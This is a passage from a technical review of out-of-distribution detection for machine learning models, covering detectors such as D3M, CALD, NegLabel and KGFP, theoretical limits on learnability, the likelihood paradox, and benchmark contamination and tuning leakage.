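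To set up D3M, developers draw many batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, they generate alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's normal answers. In operation, D3M computes the same rate for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if that rate is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded rates.

The researchers tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of batches in which it raised an alarm:

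| Change | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| A newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The results for heart patients varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points. To test D3M on a harmless change, the researchers used a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The model's performance barely fell on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. But like an ensemble, D3M misses errors that every version makes.

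*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that make predictions from a new table of data without retraining. Its method, CALD, briefly adjusts the model to contradict its own answers on the new batch while staying correct on a labelled familiar set. These aims conflict when the batch is familiar. They conflict less when the batch is very different, which leaves a lower error on the familiar set, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful changes and had the best balance on harmless ones.

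CALD's false alarm guarantee covers only batches from the original distribution. With 99 calibration runs and a 5% level, it limits the false alarm rate to 6%, but a harmless change in the inputs can push the rate higher. The researchers also prove that CALD's signal appears when a change is severe enough, but when they estimated the required condition on ten of their benchmarks, none met it.

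## Can a detector be guaranteed to catch what nobody anticipated?

Conformal p-values and martingales limit false alarms but not misses. A limit on misses would have to hold for inputs that nobody has seen, so it can't be guaranteed without assumptions about those inputs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Seleznova and colleagues prove that for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is a novel distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. Let a be the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags and b the share of novel inputs that it flags. If half of all inputs are novel, the chance of an error is

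½ × a + ½ × (1 − b) = ½ × (1 + a − b).

Guessing is wrong half the time, so the detector beats guessing only if b is greater than a. But under the theorem, we can choose the novel distribution after seeing the detector, so we can put all the novelties among the inputs it accepts. Then b is 0 and the error is at least ½, or 52.5% if the false alarm rate is 5%. A detector that flags everything leaves no accepted inputs where we could put novelties, but its a and b are both 1, so its error is also ½.

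It is easy to imagine out-of-scope inputs that real detectors would miss. A Mahalanobis detector accepts any input whose features are close to a class centre, and a monitor that checks brightness and entropy accepts any picture with ordinary values of both.

The proof doesn't require novel inputs to differ from familiar ones, so it also covers a "novel" source that produces exactly the same images. A detector that misses those is hardly at fault. It is more useful to ask what developers can guarantee if they assume that the two kinds of input differ in some definite way.

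### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study this question using PAC learning, the standard theory of when a machine can learn from examples (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct"). A training procedure A receives a set S of n familiar examples and picks a detector from a set H. Detection is learnable if, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration,

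average of [ R(A(S)) − lowest R(h) for any h in H ] ≤ ε(n),

where R is the expected error and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, with enough familiar examples, the procedure gets as close as we like to the best detector in H without ever seeing a novelty.

Ordinary classification can meet this standard for every possible distribution, but novelty detection can't. One obstacle is that familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose the familiar class is cats, foxes are novel, and some blurred photographs could show either. The detector should accept those photographs if foxes are rare and flag them if foxes are common, but it can't learn which to do from training data that contain only cats.

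Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues prove this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) for sets of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways the set can divide inputs into accepted and flagged. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, and neural networks generally have one. Fang, Li and colleagues find similar limits when they measure success by AUROC.

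One exception is when familiar and novel inputs never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough network can then learn to separate them. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even the small format of CIFAR-10 allows about 10^7,398 of them, so the number of examples needed could be impractically large. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar inputs and on every kind of novelty under consideration. Fang and colleagues conclude that far novelty is learnable under suitable conditions, that near novelty is an open question, and that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

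Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the standard by also counting a problem as learnable if the procedure always finishes with a good detector, even if nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. Under this weaker standard, assuming that familiar and novel inputs never coincide is still not enough to make detection learnable.

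Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the only novel input is one number that never occurs in familiar data. No finite sample of familiar numbers is enough to identify it. If 10% of inputs are novel, accepting everything gives an error rate of 10%, and no procedure can guarantee a rate below 9% for every such problem.

They then add further assumptions:

| Assumption | Learnable? |
|---|---|
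| Familiar and novel inputs never coincide | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes |
| They never coincide, and the probability density of one of them changes no faster than a known rate | Yes |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex | No, with two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar data have a density, so that no probability sits on the region's edge | Yes, but with no fixed sample size |

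For the two plain "yes" rows, a fixed number of examples is enough if developers also know a limit on the size of the familiar region.

The gap assumption leads to a simple detector that accepts any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts a novelty, because no novelty is that close, and its false alarms decrease as the training set grows. But the training set may have to be enormous. Ten cells of width 0.1 cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion. Real data usually fill much less of the space, which reduces the number of examples needed by an amount that is hard to calculate.

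Some of these assumptions concern only the familiar data, so an operator can at least look for violations. Convexity, for example, means that a blend of two familiar inputs is always familiar too. This is false for raw photographs, because a blend of two street scenes is a double exposure.

The gap is harder to check because it depends on the novelties. Developers who anticipate foxes can collect pictures of foxes and measure how far they are from the cats, but they can't do this for a novelty nobody has thought of. The gap also depends on whether the distance compares the images themselves or their features inside a model, because two very different images can have nearly identical features.

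### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Model-side detectors measure unusual features or uncertain labels instead of novelty. Li and colleagues trace this problem to how classifiers learn. Training a classifier to separate its own classes doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, Mahalanobis distances computed from its features separated them from the trained classes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, about the same as for real trucks.

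#### The oracle test

A three-class model is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four models trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD (other kinds of object), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures. For each pairing of model and collection, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on the features of both familiar and novel images. No real detector could be trained this way, because it would need examples of the novelty in advance.

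On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar inputs from novel ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based detector, which is slightly too strong because their oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, and a more flexible boundary might do better. But an ordinary detector is unlikely to find a better boundary than the oracle's, because it sees no novel examples.

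Real detectors also did much worse than the oracle, mainly because of irrelevant features. When the researchers used the novel images to choose which directions in the feature space to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions differed for each kind of novelty. In one model, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from theory, deriving different useful features from different assumptions about the novelties.

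This is the no-free-lunch theorem in a practical form. Developers have to decide which differences count, and the familiar data alone don't tell them.

#### Uncertain but familiar, confident but novel

Output-based detectors can also flag familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so the classifier rightly has low confidence in any one label. In Li and colleagues' tests, output-based scores distinguished such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models also often assigned high confidence to pictures of stripes, which belong to none of their classes, and detection of those was close to chance. Across 14 models and the three novel collections, output-based detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

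They found the same weakness in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar pairs. With its threshold set to accept 95% of those familiar pairs, the detector also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, so it was useless for telling the two sources apart. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have labelled many of its pairs correctly, and an operator might not have wanted an alarm for those.

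Some poor results come from faulty tests instead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a different set of benchmarks and finds that the "novel" images in one of them included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still finds the same kind of gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle, and presents its result as an addition to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal.

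### Larger models, ensembles and sample novelties

A larger model trained on more varied data learns more features, so it is more likely to learn the one a detector needs. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to a very large version of DINOv2. Detection improved with size, but slowly on ImageNet-OOD, where the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 for the largest model. The best ordinary detector was well behind the oracle at every size. Choosing the right directions would have closed much of that gap, so a larger model doesn't remove the need to know what to look for.

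Ensembles measure the disagreement among models that comes from limited training data. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement should disappear as the familiar data grow, even though novel inputs would still exist. They trained a final layer on top of fixed ImageNet features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how uncertain its weights were. As they added training data, the uncertainty shrank and detection worsened, approaching that of a single model. The argument is most convincing for a simple layer like this. Large networks can agree on every familiar input and still disagree elsewhere, so an ensemble of them may remain useful even with plenty of data, although there is no guarantee that they will disagree on a particular novel input.

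Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to have low confidence on sample novelties, improved detection of most new classes in the tests. It didn't help with handwritten digits, probably because the sample novelties were everyday photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that looked different but still had a correct label. A model trained to have low confidence on anything unusual will also have low confidence on unusual inputs it could have handled.

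Adding an "anything else" class has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Why generative models favour some novel images

A generative model does not depend on the features a classifier happened to learn, so it was surprising when *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that such models can give novel images higher likelihood than familiar ones. The standard example is the CIFAR-10 model mentioned earlier, which gives higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Later papers call this the likelihood paradox and give conflicting explanations for it.

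#### Simple images

One explanation is that simple images are easier to predict. In a smooth image, each pixel is nearly the same as its neighbour, so the model can give the correct value a high probability. Suppose that probability is 1/4 for each value in a plain image and 1/64 in a detailed one, or 2 and 6 bits per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the totals are 6,144 and 18,432 bits, and the plain image gets a far higher likelihood regardless of what it shows.

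*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. The paper proposes a score that corrects for complexity and reports results comparable to or better than those of the best detectors of the time. The correction removes one misleading influence, but it doesn't make the model sensitive to what the image shows.

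#### Likely points and typical points

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation. In high dimensions, samples rarely fall near the points with the highest density. For example, if 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where every number is 0, at about e^1,536 times the density of an ordinary sample. But a sample's distance from that point is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. If the numbers represent an image and 0 stands for mid-grey, the image with the highest density is plain grey, and it almost never occurs.

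Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag an input if its likelihood is unusually high or unusually low compared with that of familiar data. This test detected the novel data in several of the difficult cases. However, what counts as typical depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues point out that the all-zero point is very atypical in its distance from the centre, but typical in the average of its 3,072 numbers.

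According to Fang and colleagues, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) rejected the typical-set explanation as implausible and argued that very small errors in the estimated density can cause the failures. If so, one might expect better models to help. Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models that fit the faces worst detected poorly, but beyond a point, a better fit made detection worse. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

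#### What likelihood leaves out

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect p(x) would answer the wrong question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is novel are proportional to

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar),

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator.

They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs come from a bell curve centred at 0, and novel ones from a bell curve centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives low likelihood to inputs far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A terrible model, centred at a huge negative number, gives lower likelihood to larger inputs, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

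The terrible model detects novelties better only because its error happens to be in the right direction. If the novelties were centred at −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. The example shows that a better fit need not mean better detection, but not that developers who know nothing about the novelties should prefer a worse fit.

A more practical difficulty is that p(x) depends on distinctions that nobody cares about. Suppose the familiar data are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and 10 equally common cat breeds. A model that tracks breeds will rate each dog breed as 100 times less likely than each cat breed, so dogs will look more novel than cats. An operator who wants to detect other animals would do better with a model that tracks only "dog" and "cat". Choosing that level of detail again requires deciding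 which differences matter.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) states that the paradox makes generative models worse than dedicated discriminative models at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Replies to the pessimistic results

#### Real novelties are not chosen by an adversary

The no-free-lunch proof uses the worst possible novelties for a given detector, but novelties such as fog and foxes aren't chosen to exploit a detector's weaknesses. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data have convenient properties and because the samples are closer to an average case than the worst case.

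This explains how a detector can be useful despite the theorem, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. To calculate an average miss rate, an operator would need to know how often each kind of novelty occurs, including kinds that nobody has imagined. The average case can also be bad, since the dogs that the three-class model missed were ordinary dogs. Attacks are even harder to detect, because an attacker can design inputs that produce familiar-looking features.

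#### Pretrained features carry outside knowledge

The impossibility results assume that the detector has only the familiar data to learn from, which isn't true of a detector that uses features from DINOv2. This is probably the most useful reply in practice, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend broad pretraining to anyone who uses a classifier for detection.

However, pretraining helps partly because the models have already seen the supposedly novel images. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply when the pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The people who collected ImageNet-21K had, in effect, anticipated those novelties. Pretraining offers less reassurance about a newly designed road sign or an unusual kind of medical scan,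 which may be missing from both datasets.

#### A definition based on support

Seleznova and colleagues respond to their own theorem by redefining "novel" to mean outside the support of the familiar distribution, where the support is the set of inputs with p(x) > 0. Under this definition, the ideal detector flags everything outside the support, so it is the same whatever the novelties are.

With this definition they can prove that certain inputs are novel. Suppose the features of all familiar inputs lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space. Any input whose features stick out of the plane must then be novel, provided that small changes to the input change its features only slightly. In practice, developers have to estimate the plane from data. Let s(x) be the squared length of the part of the features within the estimated plane, divided by their total squared length. Then x is certainly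 novel if

s(x) < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε),

where λ measures how much familiar features vary in the plane's weakest direction and ε is the largest possible error in the estimated variation.

If ε is a tenth of λ, the limit is about 0.78. Features of (3, 4, 12), with the first two numbers in the plane, give s = 25/169, or about 0.15, so that input is certainly novel. Features of (3, 4, 1) give about 0.96, which is above the limit, so the test can't determine whether that input is novel. If ε is a third of λ or more, the limit is zero or below, and the test can't certify any input as novel. It also can't do so if familiar features fill the whole space.

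The certificate guarantees that some alarms are correct, but an input that raises no alarm may still be unfamiliar. For example, features of (300, 400, 0) lie exactly in the plane, so the test accepts them even if no familiar input has features nearly that large.

Under this definition, nothing is novel if camera noise follows a bell curve, because every possible image then has some tiny probability and so falls within the support. Seleznova and colleagues avoid this by taking the familiar distribution to cover only inputs that the model can classify correctly, which brings the definition close to the model scope. But then the training data no longer show where the boundary is, because a model can fail on inputs much like those it trained on. Even where the support has a clear edge, Garov and Chaudhuri's result still applies, so no finite set of familiar examples is enough to find that edge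 without further assumptions.

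## How well do novelty detectors do in tests, and do they catch the model's errors?

Researchers can't test a detector on every possible novelty, so they treat one dataset as familiar and another as novel, run the detector on both, and measure how well its scores separate them. For photographs, the familiar dataset is usually ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists the novel datasets that the OpenOOD benchmark pairs with it: two near ones (SSB-hard and NINCO) and three far ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).

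A harder version of the benchmark, called full-spectrum, adds degraded and restyled pictures of the familiar classes and counts them as familiar, so a detector loses marks for flagging a sketch of a dog just because it is a sketch.

Papers usually report the AUROC and a miss rate. The miss rates below are all for a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

### Scores on OpenOOD

Many recent detectors use CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and phrases in one feature space, with each picture near the phrases that describe it. MCM (2022) compares a picture with the names of the familiar classes and flags it if no name clearly fits best. NegLabel (2024) also compares it with thousands of "negative labels", which are words for things outside the familiar classes. Its score is the share of the total match that goes to familiar names:

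s(x) = Σ_familiar e^(100c) / (Σ_familiar e^(100c) + Σ_negative e^(100c)),

where c is the cosine similarity between the picture and a word, which is higher when they match better. A low score is suspect.

Suppose a picture of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, has a similarity of 0.28 to the familiar name "electric ray", and no other familiar name comes close. If the only negative label is "lighthouse", with a similarity of 0.20, the score is above 0.999 and the detector accepts the picture. If the list also includes "Denison barb", with a similarity of 0.30, the score falls to about 0.12.

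Two newer detectors, InterNeg from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and the detector in *TINS* (2026), create extra negative labels while they run, using inputs that already look novel. The table compares them with older detectors. RMDS is a variant of Mahalanobis distance, and SCALE adjusts a classifier's activations before computing an energy score. The two papers give no miss rates for RMDS or SCALE.

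| Detector | Year | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near misses | Far misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMDS | 2021 | 0.80 | 0.93 | – | – |
| MCM | 2022 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 79% | 69% |
| SCALE | 2024 | 0.81 | 0.97 | – | – |
| NegLabel | 2024 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 69% | 24% |
| InterNeg | 2026 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 65% | 17% |
| TINS | 2026 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 58% | 13% |

Compared with the results from 2024 and earlier, detection has improved mainly for far novelties, which CLIP-based detectors now miss much less often than MCM did. On near novelties, the best CLIP-based detector is only slightly better than SCALE, which works on an ordinary classifier, and it still misses more than half of the novel images. The main practical gain is that CLIP-based detectors need little or no training on the familiar data. InterNeg and TINS use 16 sample images per class.

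Better classifiers have made a bigger difference. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The table gives the lowest miss rate any detector achieved on each of two classifiers. ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet-1k. EVA-02 is about twelve times as large and was trained on much more data before its final training on ImageNet-1k.

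| Novel images | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31% | 1% |
| OpenImage-O | 45% | 6% |
| Textures | 34% | 21% |
| NINCO | 59% | 17% |
| SSB-hard | 73% | 33% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80% | 65% |

These figures somewhat overstate the performance an operator can expect, because the researchers chose the best detector for each row after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose one beforehand.

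#### A harder set of near novelties

The last row of the table is for a new collection that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Trained annotators checked these using image searches, descriptions from a language model and comparisons with similar classes. They found that 655 clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 contained an object from one of those classes, and the annotators couldn't decide about the other 980.

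In most benchmarks, the familiar and novel images come from different sources, so a detector can tell them apart partly by style. In this test, both come from the same source and differ only in content. With each of the eight classifiers, every detector missed at least 64% of the novel images.

The test is probably harder than ordinary use, because the people who labelled ImageNet mislabelled every image in it. The training images came from the same labelling process, so they probably include similar mistakes. A classifier trained on Denison barbs labelled as electric rays is unlikely to flag other Denison barbs as novel.

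CLIP-like models did better when the negative labels were closely related to the familiar classes. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 close relatives of each familiar class, which gave about 19,600 labels. With these labels, eight models missed an average of 59% of novel objects, compared with 75% when the labels came from a general dictionary. The best model missed 51%. The average fell to 14% when the researchers supplied the novel objects' true names, which shows that the models could recognise most of the objects but the detectors had lacked the right labels.

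Detection using the close relatives as negative labels was much worse for far novelty, missing 40% of the iNaturalist plants, compared with 1% using the dictionary words. Choosing negative labels is another way of deciding which differences matter, and the theoretical results imply that this can't be decided from the familiar data.

### Familiar objects in the "novel" images

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common novel collections and found that many contained objects from ImageNet-1k's classes. Some came from classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k's. For example, Places, a collection of scenes, has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet-1k has a class for hay. Others contained a familiar object by chance, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

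Contamination can penalise the better model. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong classifier confidently recognised oranges, a familiar class, in the background, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. A weaker classifier mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey but had low confidence, so the benchmark counted this as a correct detection of novelty.

Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image for familiar objects. They also released cleaned samples of the older collections, which Rozumnyi and colleagues used to retest EVA-02:

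| Collection | Images with a familiar object | EVA-02 misses, full set | EVA-02 misses, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 60% | 25% | 9% |
| Species | 57% | 40% | 15% |
| SSB-hard | 42% | 33% | 24% |
| Textures | 26% | 21% | 10% |
| OpenImage-O | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| iNaturalist plants | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The cleaned samples have only 153 to 383 images each, so small differences between them mean little. Cleaning reduced the average miss rate across all eleven collections tested from 23% to 12%.

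SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near test. A detector that responded only to whether a picture contained a familiar object, and accepted 95% of the pictures that did, would accept about 40% of SSB-hard. The benchmark would count all of those as misses, so part of the poor performance on near novelty comes from the test itself.

Very low scores on contaminated sets are also suspicious. The same ideal detector would accept about 57% of Places, but EVA-02 accepted 25%, and *TINS* reports 13%. If these were the usual Places images, both detectors must have flagged many pictures that contained familiar objects. They probably reacted to the whole scene, which tends to look different from an ImageNet picture even when it contains an ImageNet object.

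Benchmark errors can also mislead later research. An earlier audit reported that one kind of detector performed badly on near novelty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* traced this result to the mistake described above, in which the detector's training data included the "novel" class.

### Tuning on the test novelties

Some detectors have settings that developers tune using novel images. A common precaution is to tune on half of a collection of novel images and test on the other half. This prevents the detector from memorising individual images, but it can still learn to recognise the collection. If the novel images are all fungi, for example, it may learn that anything resembling ImageNet's mushroom class is novel. That rule works on the other half of the collection but would not detect a new kind of dog.

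Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect by tuning each detector in two ways and testing both versions on the same half of a novel collection. They tuned the first version on the other half of that collection and the second only on different novel collections. The difference shows how much of the detector's score depended on being tuned on images from the collection it was tested on.

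One of their detectors finds the weighted sum of the model's features that best separates familiar images from novel ones. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its average AUROC was 0.99 when its tuning included the test collection and 0.92 when it didn't. A distance score with no tuning reached 0.89, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain from tuning disappeared when the test collection was left out. With CIFAR-100, leaving it out lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.75, below the untuned score's 0.81, so tuning on known novelties had made the detector worse at finding new ones.

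The number of adjustable parameters mattered less than the information the detector received. The drop was much larger for detectors whose input showed which familiar class an image resembled than for those given only a summary of its distances to all the classes. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection, which is common practice, did not measurably inflate the results.

*TINS* chose three settings using four collections of novel images, then reported an average miss rate of 7% on the same four. This probably didn't improve the reported rate much, because the results changed little when the settings varied. A bigger concern is that the detector learns from the test images as they arrive, so when thousands of novel images come from the same collection, the early ones help it catch the later ones. It wouldn't have this advantage in a car that meets a single strange object.

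Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warned in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that tests with only two datasets can give optimistic results. They proposed using three, so that the novel inputs in the final test come from a source the detector has never seen.

### When pretraining covers the "novel" classes

A pretrained model may do well in tests because its training data already included the "novel" objects, as the comparison of 54 models showed. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the usual tests rely on common objects that overlap with CLIP's pretraining data, and recommends specialised images instead, such as pathology slides and satellite pictures.

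This overlap matters when interpreting the finding that CLIP-like models missed only 14% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k novelties when given the right names. Giving a model the name "Denison barb" helps only if the model has already learned what that fish looks like.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed list of familiar classes can't define novelty for vision-language models. They collected 30,752 images for 553 phrases, including recent inventions, fictional things, cultural objects and unusual viewpoints, and tested whether 37 of these models matched each image to its phrase.

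An image matched a phrase if their similarity was above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold separately for each model, so that no more than about 5% of unrelated reference images would match any of the phrases. The share of images recognised ranged from 1% to 80% across models. An image can therefore be familiar to one model and novel to another, even if the operator gives both the same list of classes. Newer models weren't consistently better. Those released in 2024 averaged 75%, and those from 2025 averaged 73%.

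These rates are rough because many of the images came from web searches and the researchers didn't check each one against its phrase. Some failures may come from pictures that don't show the object. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a newer model will recognise more of the unusual things it encounters.

### The extrapolation test

Developers can avoid several of these problems by using part of their own data as the novel inputs. For the extrapolation test in Poretschkin and colleagues' assessment catalogue, developers hold out part of the data, retrain without it, and check whether the detector flags it.

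For example, the developers of a driving system could remove every image of snow, retrain both the model and the detector on the rest, and set the threshold using familiar images they had kept aside. They could then run the detector on the snow images, count the misses, and repeat the test with tunnels, night driving or lorries. All the images come from the same cameras and labelling process, so the detector can't succeed by recognising a different dataset. Henzinger and colleagues tested their box monitor in a similar way by leaving out whole classes.

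The held-out part has to differ from the rest of the data in a way that should trigger an alarm. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a model that detects cataracts in close-up pictures of eyes. A picture of another part of the body is outside the intended data, but a close-up of a new patient's eye is not, even though the model was not trained on it. Holding out random patients therefore tests for false alarms, while holding out a kind of image tests for misses.

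Retraining can be expensive, and the test is difficult to apply to a detector built on a pretrained model such as DINO, because developers can remove snow from their own data but not from the pictures DINO was trained on. The test also covers only novelties that developers already have examples of. It shows how the detector handles several novelties it was not prepared for, which is useful evidence of how it will handle the next one but not a guarantee.

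The developers can also measure the retrained model's accuracy on the held-out images. If the model still recognises 97% of pedestrians in snow, it's not clear that the detector should flag snow.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues recommend testing a monitor by counting how many of the model's wrong answers it catches, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. This needs no new kind of monitor, and it takes little extra work because test images already have correct labels.

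Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as familiar data. They paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool the model. Testing each pairing on two kinds of neural network gave 54 test cases.

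A perfect novelty detector, one that flags every novel image and no familiar ones, would still miss the model's errors on familiar images. In tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors, and the median was lower for altered and adversarial images.

Approximate figures for CIFAR-10 show why. The model gets about 630 of 10,000 familiar images wrong. The test adds 10,000 images from new classes, all of which the model gets wrong, so the perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. But half the inputs in this test are novel. If there were only 100 novel images for every 10,000 familiar ones, the same detector would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. In ordinary use, where novel inputs are rare, most of a model's errors may be on familiar inputs.

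With altered images, the perfect detector also rejects correct answers. At a brightness factor of 3, it flags every image, although the model answers about 55% of them correctly.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, maximum softmax probability, energy, and the last two combined with ReAct, a method that caps unusually high activations. The ranking depended on what they measured. The box monitor caught the largest share of the model's errors but didn't stand out at catching novel images. ReAct's benefit was also clearest when they counted errors. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects novel images could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

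The absolute results are optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold at the value that worked best on the test data. The box monitor has no such threshold, so they used it to test a simple improvement: building the boxes without the training images that the network got wrong. A box monitor normally treats those images as safe examples, and one of the networks got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless alarms.

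Novelty that is irrelevant to the task can also cause needless alarms. Suppose a robot learns to drive along corridors with white ceilings and then enters one with a black ceiling. A detector that compares whole images will probably raise an alarm, even though the robot steers by the walls and floor. If the robot stops in every corridor with a black ceiling, its operators will soon want to switch the detector off.

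### Predicting missed objects directly

To catch a model's errors, developers can train a monitor on examples of them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. Their monitor, KGFP, predicts whether YOLOv8 has missed a person anywhere in an image.

The KGFP study ran YOLOv8 on about 64,000 photographs of people from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. An image counted as "safe" if YOLOv8 found every person in it and "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one. KGFP compares YOLOv8's internal activations with a description of the whole image from DINO. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

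In the main test, the researchers set the threshold so that KGFP would reject 5% of safe images. They then measured what share of the people in the accepted images YOLOv8 found. They also applied the same threshold to six new kinds of image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | COCO photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six new kinds |
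|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| DINO features with error labels | 69.1% | 65.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour detector separated safe images from unsafe ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.93 for KGFP. The images were all familiar, so measuring novelty did little to identify the ones in which YOLOv8 missed someone.

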